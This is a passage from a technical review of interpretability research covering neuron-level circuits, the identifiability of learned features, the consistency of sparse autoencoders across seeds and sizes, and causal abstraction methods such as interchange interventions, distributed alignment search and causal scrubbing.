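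The neurons in these circuits also have recognisable roles. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Scaling up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. The full circuit is less tidy than this hand-picked example, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

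In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked at all of a model's predictions instead of a single task. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, in which each MLP layer contains many small MLPs (experts) and a router chooses a few of them for each token. For every token in every layer, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the remaining 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

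Because the loss is an average, that figure could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that one token in a hundred became about four times as hard. The difference matters to a researcher looking for rare failures. The count also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculates that, with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%.

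The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models need a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rises:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
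| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of this increase may come from how it is measured, since larger models start with a lower loss and 2.9% of that is a smaller allowance. Even so, a complete explanation of one prediction in the largest Gemma model would have to include about 286,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 because their circuit just had to preserve the preference for one verb over another. Whatever the two sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb should come next, could stay at its average value. The evidence for sparsity per task is much better than the evidence for sparsity per prediction.

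Neurons may also be unusually likely to match features in mixtures of experts. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons each, and found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, especially when the router used fewer experts. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that much of this selectivity comes from how the router sorts tokens. When an ordinary clustering method sorted the same tokens, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Cammarata, by contrast, reports that dense models and mixtures of experts look roughly alike.

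### Can people describe what neurons do?

Even if a network relies on few neurons at a time, each neuron could serve an incomprehensible mixture of purposes. Cammarata addresses this possibility with preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", so a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, counts as two poles with one job each. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

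Deciding what counts as one job takes judgement, as Cammarata admits. A neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly on other sea voyages and on steam engines, so whether it has one job depends on which activations the auditor considers weak enough to ignore. He attributes much of the remaining mess to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explanation is plausible when someone has watched the neuron develop, but too easy otherwise, because an imaginative auditor can connect almost any two things by a chain of small steps. It would help to know how often the same auditor finds such a chain for a random mixture of inputs. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

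Tigges and colleagues rely less on judgement. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its firings into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which Tigges and colleagues tested. In one test, a judge model given only the description distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In another, activations simulated from the description replaced the real ones. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.

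The detection test is fairly lenient. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on Colorado and, rarely, on tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would still separate nearly all its firings from random text. The simulation test is harder to pass with a partial explanation, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

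In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked more at what a neuron adds to the model's output and less at what makes it fire. They did so because a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is always its activation times one fixed vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description of the neuron's inputs had not mentioned the name.

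In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the network. Facts were still spread out, since making the model get one wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to the fact.

The 1% figure is compatible with a much higher rate of polysemanticity in the older sense. The "John" neuron has at least two features if a feature is a property of the input, and one if a feature is a contribution to the output. Shone and Dunlap have good reason to prefer the second definition when the aim is to explain what a model is about to write, but the neuron would be a poor detector for password-cracking tools.

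All these descriptions depend on the text the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a post by testingthewaters, argues that interpretability is supposed to help with situations nobody has anticipated, so descriptions that work on familiar text prove little. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a useful minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

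Tigges and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their agents used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions hold somewhat beyond the text they came from. But the agents were looking for more of the described behaviour. Answering the objection requires looking for strange inputs that make a neuron fire when its description gives no reason to expect it.

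### Are neurons the only good units?

Neurons would be the uniquely correct features if no other set of units described the network equally well. None of these studies tests that claim. Arora and colleagues come closest, with a comparison in which neurons and SAE features tied. If two different sets of units give equally small circuits, smallness cannot determine which set is right. Arora and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion, that researchers should get as far as they can with neurons before training anything else. Neurons also have the practical advantage of reproducing the MLP block exactly, whereas an SAE leaves an error that researchers still have to explain.

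A network can also have more than one useful set of units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even if neurons were the right features for the MLP blocks, that would leave open what the features of the residual stream are. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that interference everywhere would create too much noise, and that the residual stream needs compression far more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 459,000 neurons write into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their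 output vectors have to overlap. Turner and colleagues expect such overlap to be a problem even for someone with a perfect list of features, because two features that never occur together can still have a large weight between them, which a person reading the weights would mistake for part of a circuit. The architecture also gives the residual stream no axes of its own, so researchers have to infer its features from the activations.

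## Can a network's features be recovered uniquely from its activations?

The activations might single out particular axes in the residual stream even if the architecture does not. Causal representation learning's model, x = g(z), can describe activations as well as texts, with x as the activation and the hidden variables z as the features. A researcher who sees only x wants to know whether x determines z, or whether quite different lists of features could have produced the same activations.

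*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes two standards for recovering features. A method is statistically identifiable if training it again gives the same result, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if the result matches the true hidden variables. Nobody knows the true variables for a language model, so in practice researchers can only test statistical identifiability. But a method that fails this test isn't structurally identifiable either, because two conflicting results can't both match the true variables.

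### Separating mixed signals

The classical results come from problems like separating two voices recorded by two microphones. Each microphone picks up a different weighted sum of the voices, so the recordings x and the voices z satisfy x = Az for some 2 × 2 matrix A. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to unmix the recordings into statistically independent signals. If the sources are independent, and at most one has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, ICA recovers them up to order and scale. Those two ambiguities are unavoidable, because the recordings stay the same if we swap the sources along with their columns of A, or double a source and halve its column.

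The Gaussian case fails because of a symmetry. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from zero. Now rotate them by any angle θ:

u₁ = z₁ cos θ − z₂ sin θ

u₂ = z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

Rotation preserves distances, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint density as z₁ and z₂ and are also independent. If R is the rotation matrix, then Az = (ARᵀ)(Rz), so the sources u with the mixing matrix ARᵀ explain the recordings exactly as well as the original sources z with A, and θ cannot be recovered from any amount of data.

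With other distributions, the original axes can be detected. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the points (z₁, z₂) fill a square. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, where u₁ can reach its maximum of √2 only if u₂ is 0. The rotated variables therefore depend on each other, so ICA can be used to rule them out.

This trace disappears if g may be nonlinear. Suppose we stretch the scale of each source until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and undo the stretching. We get a new pair of independent variables with the same distributions as the old pair, although each new variable blends both old ones. A suitable change to g makes the new pair produce the same data. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence alone isn't enough to identify the sources of a nonlinear mixture, and Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result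 in 2019 for neural networks trained to separate the factors behind their data. Joshi and colleagues conclude from these results that the useful question is which extra assumptions or data would make recovery possible.

One kind of extra data is pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe a method, the sparse shift autoencoder, that provably recovers the concepts that vary across such pairs, up to order and scale. But if two concepts, such as sentiment and topic, always change together in the pairs, the method recovers some combination of them instead of each one separately.

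### What next-token prediction fixes

A language model's output probabilities put a further constraint on its activations. Let h(x) be the final vector for a context x, with d dimensions, and let w(y) be the vector for token y in the output matrix. The model assigns the probability

p(y | x) = exp(h(x) · w(y)) / Σ exp(h(x) · w(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Take any invertible matrix B, replace every h with Bh, and undo the change in the output matrix by replacing every w with B⁻ᵀw, where B⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of B. Then

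(Bh) · (B⁻ᵀw) = hᵀBᵀB⁻ᵀw = h · w

The logits and probabilities all stay the same. Adding one fixed vector to every w(y) also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the logits for a context by the same amount.

The angles between vectors do change. Suppose two contexts have final vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with cosine similarity 0. The matrix that sends (a, b) to (a + cb, b) keeps the first vector fixed and sends the second to (c, 1). Their cosine becomes c/√(1 + c²), which is 0.995 for c = 10 and −0.995 for c = −10. The same predictions are therefore compatible with almost any cosine. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the training loss depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so there is no obvious reason to expect their ordinary inner products to be meaningful.

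Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under one condition this linear ambiguity is the only one. Suppose two models with final vectors h and h′ of the same dimension d assign equal probabilities to every token in every context. Then the logarithm of the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities is also equal in both models. The normalising sums cancel in the ratio, which leaves

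(w(y₁) − w(y₂)) · h(x) = (w′(y₁) − w′(y₂)) · h′(x)

for every pair of tokens y₁ and y₂. Choose d pairs, and make their difference vectors the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀh(x) = L′ᵀh′(x) for every context. If both matrices are invertible,

h′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ h(x)

so a single linear map takes one model's final vectors to the other's. The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is the diversity condition. It needs at least d + 1 tokens, which is easy to satisfy in a model like GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. Roeder and colleagues also trained pairs of models and found that their representations came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training.

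Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, dropped both the diversity condition and the assumption that the models have the same number of dimensions. If the final vectors h(x) fill three dimensions but all the differences between output vectors lie in a plane, the component of h(x) perpendicular to the plane never affects a probability. Two models can therefore make identical predictions even if their perpendicular components are unrelated. Marconato and colleagues proved that the parts of the vectors that do affect the probabilities are still linearly related between such models. Some linear properties of those parts therefore hold either in every model with the same predictions or in none.

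For example, the difference between the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part that matters, this is true exactly when

log [p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β · log [p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)]

for some fixed nonzero β and every context x. This kind of parallelism is thus a fact about the model's predictions. Researchers also see parallel vectors when they plot the directions in which whole representations vary most, although the theorem allows distortions large enough to hide them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the choice of dimension, the architecture or the training algorithm favours some of the equivalent models over others.

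These theorems have three limitations. They concern the final vectors, while most interpretability research examines earlier layers. They assume that two models make exactly the same predictions, but separately trained models don't. They also compare one learned representation with another, and *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) notes that this leaves open how either relates to the true hidden variables.

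### Choosing how to measure angles

Park and colleagues propose resolving the ambiguity with an inner product based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other. Language and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all the combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, since a word can't undergo both. They call an inner product causal if it makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular.

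To find one in practice, they assume that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(w)⁻¹ v

where Cov(w) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. This quantity does not depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. If a matrix C transforms all the output vectors, u and v become Cu and Cv, the covariance becomes C Cov(w) Cᵀ, and the factors of C cancel. The formula still includes a free choice. Perpendicularity leaves d numbers undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so.

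In experiments on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the directions of separable concepts were mostly close to perpendicular under this inner product. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, and rescaling by the inverse covariance can itself bring vectors closer to perpendicular. The inner product may be a reasonable convention, but near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence that it captures the structure of concepts.

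Similar ambiguities arise inside the network. An attention head computes its weights from inner products between "query" and "key" vectors, so an invertible change to the queries can be undone in the keys. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss a method that saves memory by discarding keys with high cosine similarity to others. This method can discard different tokens for two sets of parameters that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues recommend stating which changes of coordinates leave a claim true. Any invertible linear change preserves the dimension of a subspace, but only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, and only rotations preserve lengths.

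Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of parameters, whose angles are real. But they think anyone who attributes those angles to more than that one network must show that the angles recur across training runs.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* reports that linear ICA can remove the remaining linear ambiguity, up to order and sign, even in existing pretrained models. But standard ICA finds at most as many sources as there are dimensions, so it can't handle superposition. It also looks for independent sources, and many concepts are correlated, as French text and mentions of Paris presumably are. SAEs replace the assumption of independence with one of sparsity. They compute

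z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z is the code, with one number per feature, and σ sets most of the code to zero. The columns of W_dec form the dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with many active entries, often through the sum of their absolute values, which is called an L1 penalty. The SAE could make an L1 penalty as small as it liked by shrinking the codes and lengthening the dictionary's columns, so training usually keeps every column at length 1. A popular variant, TopK, does without the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of each code.

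Sparsity matters because reconstruction alone doesn't determine the dictionary. Replacing W_dec with W_dec B and z with B⁻¹z leaves x̂ unchanged for any invertible B. If every activation lies on one of two lines through zero, a dictionary with one direction along each line needs only one active feature per activation, while a rotated dictionary usually needs two. Yao and colleagues note that the squared error also depends on the coordinates of the activations. Only rotations of those coordinates preserve the error, so two models that make identical predictions can yield different SAE dictionaries if their final vectors are stretched differently.

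*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song et al., 2025) reviews the classical conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique up to order and scale. The first is that the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, is greater than 2k. This rules out two different descriptions of one activation, as Peng and colleagues' condition on dictionaries does. The pentagon has a spark of 3, so it again meets the condition only for k = 1. The second condition is that the data contain sufficiently diverse combinations of features. If two features always appear together in the same proportion, no method can tell them from a single feature.

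Peng and colleagues proved a stronger result for their exact model, with M features of which at most K are active at once. They assume that every set of K features occurs together with freely varying strengths. Any other dictionary that describes the activations exactly and meets the same stability condition then can't use fewer than K features per description. If it has fewer than M features in total, it needs at least 2K of them for some text.

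An example from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows why the assumption about strengths matters. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features describes a blue square with two features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine combinations needs only one, "blue square", so a sparsity penalty favours it. If colours and shapes are either on or off, both dictionaries are exact. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary separately, the direction of their sum changes, so the "blue square" feature alone can't describe it exactly. Peng and colleagues' theorem applies only to the second case. Whether concepts in a language model vary in strength this freely is an empirical question.

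Other theorems rely on different assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown, and identifies the smallest set that fits. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs fully recover the true features when these are so sparse that almost every input has at most one active. SAEs for language models describe real activations less sparsely, commonly using dozens of features per token.

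### Why trained SAEs may miss the unique answer

Even when a unique dictionary exists, an SAE may not find it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) identifies three obstacles. First, the classical theory allows negative codes, but most SAEs allow only positive ones, so they may use two dictionary entries for opposite ends of one direction. Second, nobody can fully check whether a learned dictionary meets the uniqueness conditions, because a dictionary of 4,096 features with 40 active at once has more than 10⁹⁶ possible combinations. Third, finding the best sparse description is hard even with a known dictionary, but the encoder is little more than one matrix multiplication.

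Nelson and colleagues also proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well yet activate different features on the same inputs, so a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. To rule this out, they require the dictionary to roughly preserve the lengths of codes, but only for combinations of features that occur in the data. If two SAEs satisfy this condition and the data contain sufficiently varied combinations, their dictionaries and codes must agree up to order, sign and an error that goes to zero with the reconstruction error.

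They then changed the standard TopK SAE in stages, first allowing negative codes, then adding a training penalty for dictionaries that distort lengths, and finally replacing the encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. They trained each version several times, both on artificial data generated from a known dictionary and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The table gives the average cosine between matched dictionary entries and the overlap between the sets of features that two SAEs activate on the same input. For both measures, 1 is perfect agreement.

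| SAE version | Artificial data: dictionary | Artificial data: active features | Pythia-160M: dictionary | Pythia-160M: active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative codes | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With length penalty too | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder too | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The artificial data contain negative codes, which puts the standard version at an unfair disadvantage, so the second row is more informative. In that row, the SAEs had learned nearly the same dictionary but still activated different features, and the better encoder removed almost all of the disagreement. SAEs can therefore disagree even if there is a unique right answer.

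On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error and the worst agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in optimisation, but it might also occur because the activations have no unique sparse description. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Do SAEs agree across random seeds?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

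For SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared across seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The fraction of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but the closest feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses some features that a person would find meaningful.

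Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per input, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, but with smaller dictionaries and L1 penalties. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss. If that is the whole explanation, better training might find a common dictionary, so their results are stronger evidence against current SAEs than against the existence of unique features.

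### Do larger dictionaries contain the smaller ones?

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 small by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE had missed, and if it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had a similar feature, so the same information is now added twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. When an SAE with 1,536 features was compared with one that had 768, 657 of the larger SAE's features fell below this threshold, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure".

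They also tested whether features in a large dictionary are indivisible. They trained a second SAE, with 2,304 features, to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in one SAE's dictionary from about four parts. The direction for Einstein broke into parts for science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words starting with "E". Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

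The second SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the original directions, and the remaining 45% may include something specific to Einstein. Related concepts could also have overlapping directions without the network building one from the others. So the result is fairly good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, but it doesn't establish that the parts are more fundamental than the combinations.

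Peng and colleagues respond to both kinds of instability with what they call the recovery principle. They proved that, if their exact model holds, a dictionary that is too small still approximately recovers the features most prevalent in its training data, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. The proof requires a suitable number of active features, a loss close to the best possible, and data in which each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others. A further theorem extends the result to hierarchies, where a narrow feature, such as a species, occurs only when a broader one does.

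This account predicts that a larger SAE will have new features, like the 657 found here, so the test is whether the old ones persist. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%. In hierarchies of places, species and word prefixes, the SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes, and some broad features disappeared at middle sizes and returned at larger ones.

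The recovery principle fits the evidence on random seeds less well. Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, should find mostly the same prevalent features, yet Paulo and Belrose found 30% agreement on Llama. Feature frequency explains only part of the disagreement. The rarest features in their SAEs were usually unshared and the most common were shared, but many unshared features fired more often than the typical shared one. Peng and colleagues could reply that those SAEs used the wrong number of active features or stopped too far from the optimum. Testing this would require varying the seed and dictionary size together on a model like Llama, with enough training to rule out poor optimisation.

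## When does a network implement a given algorithm?

Even a complete and unique list of features would not show how the network uses them. In causal abstraction, a researcher instead starts with a candidate algorithm and tests whether parts of the network play the roles of its variables. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose this as a common foundation for mechanistic interpretability that covers patching, ablation and SAEs.

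### Matching interventions

In this theory, the network and the algorithm are both causal models. A causal model consists of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others, and an intervention replaces a rule with a fixed value. To compare a network N with an algorithm A, the researcher supplies two maps. The map τ translates a complete state of the network (all its inputs, activations and outputs) into values for the algorithm's variables. The map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

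τ(state of N under i) = state of A under ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω translates. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. Usually each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of neurons, the groups don't overlap, and τ ignores any neurons left over.

Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers in two steps, S = a + b and then Y = S + c. A network has two hidden neurons, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, and outputs y = h₁ + h₂. Let τ assign the value of h₁ to S and the value of y to Y, and let ω map the intervention "set h₁ to 9" to "set S to 9", and likewise for other values.

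Geiger and colleagues use "interchange intervention" to mean patching a value from a source input into a run on a base input. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source be (4, 5, 10). On the source, h₁ is 9, and inserting that value into the base run makes the network output 9 + 3 = 12. In the algorithm, S is also 9 on the source, and inserting it into the base run also gives 12, so the test passes.

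A rival algorithm computes T = b + c and then Y = a + T. It gives the right total for every input, so we can't distinguish it from the original by the network's ordinary behaviour. Suppose h₂ represents T. On the source, h₂ is 10, so the swap makes the network output 3 + 10 = 13. But T is 15 on the source, so the algorithm outputs 1 + 15 = 16, and the test fails. T can't be read from the hidden layer in any other way either, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 3, but T is 5 for the first and 4 for the second.

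For a small enough network, researchers can check every case. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand for a task they call hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm checks each pair, then compares the results, and four neurons in the network correspond to each check. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which allow 6,561 pairs of a base and a source and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. Their code confirmed that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

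### Interchange intervention accuracy

Language models have far too many inputs for such a check, so researchers take a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. The score depends on how the researcher chooses bases and sources. If each source is the same as its base, IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. On a yes-or-no task where half the interventions should change the answer, an alignment whose interventions have no effect scores 50% if the network solves the task.

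IIA also compares only outputs. Suppose a researcher claims that h₁ in the addition network stores the pair (a, b), and that the network adds all three numbers in its last step. Every swap of h₁ would pass, giving the claim a perfect IIA, because under either description the source affects the output only through a + b. But h₁ = 9 could come from (4, 5) or (5, 4), so h₁ doesn't store the pair. The claim fails the formal definition because no τ can recover a and b from h₁.

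### Learning where a variable is

So far each variable has had its own neuron. Suppose instead that the addition network has hidden neurons

h₁ = a + b + 2c

h₂ = a + b − 2c

and outputs (3h₁ + h₂)/4, which is again a + b + c. With the same base and source as before, the algorithm predicts 12. Swapping h₁ gives 21 and swapping h₂ gives 4, so neither neuron plays the role of S.

A change of coordinates solves the problem. Let u = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and v = (h₁ − h₂)/2, so that u = a + b and v = 2c. The new axes are the neurons' axes rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. The base has u = 3 and v = 6, and the source has u = 9. Replacing only the base's u with the source's gives u = 9 and v = 6, so h₁ = 15 and h₂ = 3. The output is (45 + 3)/4 = 12, as predicted.

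Distributed alignment search (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds such coordinates automatically. The researcher fixes the network's parameters and decides how many dimensions each variable will occupy. For each base and source, DAS rotates the activations, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to minimise

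−Σ log p(y* | base, swap)

where y* is the algorithm's output under the matching intervention. The researcher computes IIA on pairs that DAS did not train on. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the procedure as patching in a transformed basis, with one subspace per variable and another for everything the algorithm leaves out. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a variant called Boundless DAS also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

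A perfect score can still mislead about what the subspace contains. In the original DAS experiments, a subspace aligned perfectly with a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". But that subspace broke down into parts that represented the identities of the words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the perfect score did not prove that the network had stored the relation itself. The subspace for simple equality did not break down in this way.

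### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether a network implements an algorithm by replacing the network's internal signals in ways that should not affect its performance if it does. As Geiger and colleagues describe it, the researcher first forms a hypothesis by assigning parts of the network to the algorithm's variables, then replaces the signal along every connection. If a connection is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the new signal comes from a random input. Otherwise, it comes from a random input on which the relevant variable has the same value as before. The score is the share of the network's original performance that remains after these replacements.

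In the simpler addition network with base input (1, 2, 3), scrubbing could take h₁ from (0, 3, 8), where a + b is also 3, and h₂ from (6, 1, 3), where c is also 3. The output stays at 6. If the hypothesis is instead that h₂ represents b + c, scrubbing could take h₂ from (7, 1, 4), where b + c is still 5. h₂ would then change from 3 to 4 and the output from 6 to 7, which counts against the hypothesis.

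Scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs are interchangeable and never intervenes on the algorithm itself, so Geiger and colleagues class it with ordinary tests of circuits. They describe each such test as comparing the network with an algorithm that has three variables: the input, the output, and whether the researcher has intervened. Wang and colleagues tested an algorithm of this kind when they scored their circuit in GPT-2 small. To test their three-step account in the same framework, they would need a variable such as which name occurs twice, and swaps that change its value.

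### If any map is allowed

DAS considers only rotations, but the definition of abstraction allows any invertible change of coordinates within a layer, however complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without a restriction on this map, almost any network can be aligned with almost any algorithm for the task the network solves.

Their theorem has five assumptions:

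- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that countably many inputs produce only countably many activation vectors, which leaves most of the continuous activation space unused. A map can therefore encode each vector so that each coordinate alone identifies the vector, and with it the input. Any coordinate then determines the value of any variable in any algorithm. Swapping a coordinate between two inputs produces a code that no input produces by itself, so the map can decode it to any unused activation vector. The proof uses one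 that makes the rest of the network give the algorithm's output. Every swap then succeeds, but only because the map works like a lookup table that already contains the answers.

This result does not apply to the small addition network, which discards information because swapping a and b leaves its hidden layer unchanged. Large networks may rarely discard information. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random parameters and unlimited numerical precision keep all inputs distinct with probability 1. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The assumption about outputs can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

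### Alignments with networks that can't do the task

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it, and it doesn't cover networks that fail the task. Sutter and colleagues studied both issues experimentally by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can learn complicated invertible maps.

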